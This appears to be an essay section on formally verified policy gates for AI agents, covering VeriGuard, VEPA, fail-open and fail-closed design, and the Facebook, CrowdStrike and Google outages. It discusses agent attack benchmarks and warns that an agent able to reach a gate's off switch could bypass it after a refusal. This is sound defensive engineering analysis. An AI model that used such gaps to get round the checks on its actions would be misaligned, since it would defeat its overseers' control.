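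A model may also copy a fault from existing code into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested whether specifications would expose incorrect programs. When a specification wrongly accepted such a program, it was more often because the faulty code had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. Misleading code explained 82% of the wrong acceptances for GPT-5.5. If the shop asks a model to write R1 and shows it a firewall that is already open to the internet, the model may treat the opening as intended. It would be safer to show the model only the requirement.

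Another test is to translate the rule back into English. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) numbers the requirements and checks that each has at least one rule and that each rule has a requirement. A model that isn't given the original text then describes each rule in English, and the system compares the description with the requirement. For the shop's database rule, an accurate description would be "forbids deleting databases that are both production and staging", which should alert an engineer. But this test can miss a mistake that the models share.

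### VeriGuard's proof

VeriGuard, which Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, developed at Google, has a model write the gate's code as well as its specification. It works in stages:

1. From a request in English, a model writes a policy function in Python and a separate set of constraints that the function must satisfy.
2. The system lists ambiguities and asks the user to resolve them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretations itself.
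3. A model writes tests, and the system revises the code until it passes.
4. A program verifier called Nagini tries to prove {C_pre} p {C_post}. This means that if the conditions C_pre hold when the function p starts, then C_post holds when it finishes.

While the agent works, another model reads the agent's input and output and fills in the function's arguments. The function then determines whether the action is allowed.

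The tests used a benchmark of attacks on agents. With Claude Sonnet 4 and no defense, 49.9% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded with VeriGuard or with a model that judged whether each action followed the policy, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard (85.1%) than with the judging model (68.3%).

The stages before the proof seem to have stopped the attacks. When Miculicich and colleagues added the stages one at a time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first draft of the policy cut successful attacks from 53.5% to about 10%, and later stages cut them to zero before Nagini had proved anything. A proof could still matter for rare inputs that the benchmark doesn't contain.

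The proof also can't reveal a mistake that appears in both the code and the constraints. Suppose a model misreads R2 and counts the hours since somebody created a backup instead of since a check succeeded. If its function allows a deletion when that number is below 24 and its constraints require exactly this, Nagini will accept the function. The gate will then allow the shop to delete a database whose only backup is unreadable. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on users checking that the constraints express what they meant.

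### Rules that change with experience

Engineers rarely think of every rule before an agent starts work. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that updates its rules from feedback on past decisions. A model first turns each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the type of action and the sensitivity of the data. Each rule lists conditions on these fields and whether to allow or refuse an action that meets them.

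When feedback shows that some decisions were wrong, a model proposes edits to the rules. A deterministic checker rejects any rule set that is badly formed or contains a conflict. For example, "refuse to delete production databases" conflicts with "allow deletion of databases unused for 30 days", because a production database could also be unused for 30 days. The checker sends this case back to the model, which tries again.

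VEPA scores each accepted candidate on how many mistakes it repairs and how many previously correct decisions it breaks. It then picks the candidate with the largest value of

min(repair, 1 − breakage)

This can favor a risky update. A candidate with a repair score of 0.6 and a breakage score of 0.3 gets min(0.6, 0.7) = 0.6. A candidate with a repair score of 0.5 and a breakage score of 0 gets min(0.5, 1) = 0.5, so VEPA chooses the first, even though it breaks some correct decisions. The shop would want to ban any update that breaks a decision under R2.

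A new rule has no effect until it has enough evidence. VEPA counts the past cases that support the rule, *s*, and those that contradict it, *c*. It then treats the rule's error rate *q* as uncertain:

q ~ Beta(α₀ + c, β₀ + s)

Here α₀ and β₀ represent VEPA's starting assumptions, before any evidence. The rule becomes active only if a cautious upper estimate of *q* is below a chosen limit. Suppose all error rates are equally likely at first (α₀ = β₀ = 1), and the engineers want to be 95% sure that the rule is wrong less than 10% of the time. If no cases contradict the rule, it needs 28 supporting cases to become active, or 298 if the limit is 1%.

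This protects the agent from rules based on a few odd examples, but the shop can't wait for 28 attempts to delete a production database before it activates a rule against them. Engineers should write the rules for such rare disasters themselves and put them into effect immediately.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the gate's decisions with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect gate and falls when the gate blocks harmless actions or misses dangerous ones. On a mixture of three benchmarks, VEPA scored about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative, which stores its lessons as text for a model to interpret. Without the conflict checker, VEPA's score fell by 0.13. With 10% of the feedback deliberately wrong, VEPA still scored about 0.81.

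On the separate benchmarks, the active rules eventually covered 80% to 89% of actions. On those actions, the F1 score was only 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another. The rules were well formed and did not conflict, but they were often wrong. Some errors may also have come from the model that fills in the records, which is outside the guarantee.

### Is the author of the rule as fallible as the agent?

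A model that writes rules can make the same mistakes as the agent those rules are meant to check. For example, both can misunderstand "unused database". The risk is greatest if the same model does both jobs, because it may misunderstand the term in the same way each time.

But a rule is easier to get right than an agent's behavior. The model writes the rule in advance, when it has time for several attempts and isn't reading logs that an attacker may have altered. Engineers can test the rule on past repairs and compare it with the previous version before relying on it. An agent makes new decisions every night, and nobody can review them all beforehand. The practical alternative, unverified AI-written rules, may also be worse. *AutoCedar* points out that AI tools already write a growing share of access rules, and that fewer than half of developers say they always verify AI-generated code before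 releasing it.

This argument depends on someone reviewing the rule. Oracle proposes a similar design for cloud operations, in which policy authors are responsible for approving whatever a model drafts. But approval can become a formality. The paid testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands. Comparing one condition with its source sentence is probably easier than judging a shell command, but a good test would be to put deliberate mistakes among the conditions and count how many the reviewers catch.

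Unlike an erratic agent, a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time, for every agent behind the gate. The shop could therefore run a new rule in log-only mode, or apply it to just one service, until it has been in use for a while.

### Facebook's audit tool

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for several hours. Facebook (2021) attributed the outage to a command sent during routine maintenance of its backbone, the network that connects its data centers. The command was meant to measure the backbone's capacity but took down all its connections. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

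An automatic safety measure then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers take themselves out of service if they can't reach the data centers. This helps when one server loses its connection, because others can take over. But with the whole backbone down, they all withdrew at once. Engineers couldn't connect remotely, many of their internal tools depended on DNS, and physical security slowed the people sent to the data centers.

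Facebook never published the command or the bug. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* reports that the company declined to add anything to its account, so outsiders can't be certain whether a proof would have helped. If the rule was correct but the tool's code didn't follow it, a proof about the code should have exposed the bug. If the tool relied on a wrong assumption about what the command would do, for example that it was a harmless measurement, a proof based on that assumption would have succeeded and the outage would still have happened.

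Security researcher Fred Cohen told Communications of the ACM that "all tools have 'bugs'" and that no single action should have such consequences. A limit on how much of the backbone one command could disconnect, enforced separately from the audit tool, might have contained the damage in either case.

### CrowdStrike's validator

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs inside the Windows kernel, where a serious error crashes the whole computer. The company often sends customers files that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed the Windows computers that loaded it.

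CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition for this type of file listed 21, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had a wildcard in the 21st position, so the program never needed to read that input. The new file required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a 21st input, went past the end of its list, and crashed.

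CrowdStrike had a validator that inspected every file before release. If *n* is the highest input that a file uses, the validator and the customers' computers needed different conditions:

Validator: n ≤ 21

Customers' computers: n ≤ 20

The faulty file had *n* = 21, so it passed. The 12 automated test cases missed the problem because they all used the wildcard too.

Verifying CrowdStrike's validator probably would not have prevented the crash. The company's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* blamed "a bug in the Content Validator", but the fuller account shows that the validator correctly applied a definition that was itself wrong, so a proof that it followed the definition would have succeeded. The engineers needed a proof that the program on customers' computers could never read past the end of its list. Even without a proof, a simple check of the list's length would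 have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one within a week.

The shop's gate could fail in the same way if the agent's tools changed after the engineers verified the rules. The engineers should test the rules, the gate and the current tools together before each release.

### Google's Service Control

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check whether each API request is authorized and within its quota. This program crashed worldwide during the outage of 12 June 2025, according to Google's report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces.

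Two weeks before the crash, Google added code for a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, but no policy used it yet, so the gradual release didn't test it. On 12 June somebody added a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

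Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the new code within 40 minutes. But in some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they needed. The largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

A verified checker could have prevented this crash, but only if the proof showed that the program gives an answer for every possible policy, including one with blank fields. Proving soundness alone wouldn't have been enough, because a gate that crashes and lets nothing through is still sound. If the engineers had assumed in the proof that every field would have a value, the proof would have succeeded and Service Control would still have crashed. Languages like Dafny, which Amazon used for its authorization engine, make programmers handle a missing value or prove that it can't occur.

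Gradual release would have helped even without a proof. Google now plans to release policy data in stages, as it already does with code, and to keep new features off by default.

### When the gate itself fails

A gate that stops working can *fail closed*, refusing every action, or *fail open*, allowing every action. After the June outage, Google decided that Service Control's checks should fail open. That is reasonable for quotas, where a broken check might let a few customers briefly use more than their share. Failing open would be much more dangerous for authorization, because strangers could read customers' data.

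Failing closed can also interrupt service. Google Cloud (2026) describes a configuration change in February 2026 that disrupted the safety filter for its Gemini models. Customers' requests to the models failed more often for almost two hours, although the models weren't the problem.

The better choice depends on the action. Let *b* be the share of requests that break the rule, *L* the loss from allowing one of them, and *D* the loss from refusing a good request. Failing open costs less on average if

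b · L < (1 − b) · D

Suppose 1% of the requests made while the gate is down are bad. If wrongly deleting a database costs the shop $1,000,000 and postponing a good deletion costs $100, allowing deletions costs an average of $10,000 per request and blocking them costs $99, so deletions should fail closed. If restoring a replica unnecessarily costs $100 and failing to restore one that is needed costs $10,000, allowing restorations costs an average of $1 per request and blocking them costs $9,900, so restorations should fail open. If an attacker can crash the gate on purpose, most of the requests that follow may be bad, so the rate from normal operation may not apply.

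Even a system that fails open correctly may not be safe for long. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* reproduces Google's explanation of a July 2025 incident in which somebody at Google disconnected the wrong network switch and cut off part of a network's control system. The network failed open as designed and kept carrying traffic. When its layout later changed, the control system couldn't update the network's information, and data began to go missing. If the shop's gate fails open, the agent should make as few changes as possible until the gate is working again.

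Engineers also need a way to switch off a broken gate without going through it. Google had built such a switch for the new quota code, but getting it ready still took about 25 minutes. At Facebook, the lack of a working remote connection delayed the recovery. The agent must not have access to this switch, because it could then bypass the gate after a refusal.

### What a proof leaves to trust

Even a proof with the right rule and working code relies on things that the proof doesn't cover.

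The model of the system may leave something out. For example, the shield for R3 doesn't account for all the replicas failing together. On 20 October 2026, a power failure took down one of the three zones in Google's UK region. If the shop had kept all its replicas in that zone, they could have failed together.

The solver or verifier may contain bugs. Engineers can check a reported violation by putting the solver's values into the formula. If the solver reports that no violation exists, they have to trust that result or run a different solver. Some solvers can also write out a proof for a much smaller program to check, which leaves less code to trust. VeriGuard treats its verifier, Nagini, as a black box, and Nagini is still a research project.

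The compiler can also introduce errors, because engineers usually prove properties of the source code, but the computer runs the compiler's output. Amazon wrote its own compiler for the authorization engine, so comparing the new engine with the old one on real traffic also tested the compiler.

The gate also has to trust the facts it receives. Google's UK outage shows how an accurate reading can still mislead a program. The data center had two power feeds, A and B, and backup generators. Engineers had disconnected B for repairs by opening its circuit breaker, a large switch, so A was carrying everything when a cable outside the building failed. The generators should have started, but the controller used this condition:

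Start if ¬voltage(A) ∧ ¬voltage(B)

B's sensor was on the utility's side of the open breaker. It correctly reported voltage, although none of that power could reach the building. The controller concluded that B was working and never started the generators. The right condition also checks whether each breaker is closed:

Start if ¬(voltage(A) ∧ closed(A)) ∧ ¬(voltage(B) ∧ closed(B))

The batteries ran out within minutes. Staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked the attempt because of the same reading. The backup controller ran the same program and used the same sensors, so it made the same mistake. The disruption lasted just over six hours.

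R2 depends on a reading of this kind. If the shop's backup tool reports success after confirming that the backup file exists, the report is accurate, but the file may still be impossible to restore.
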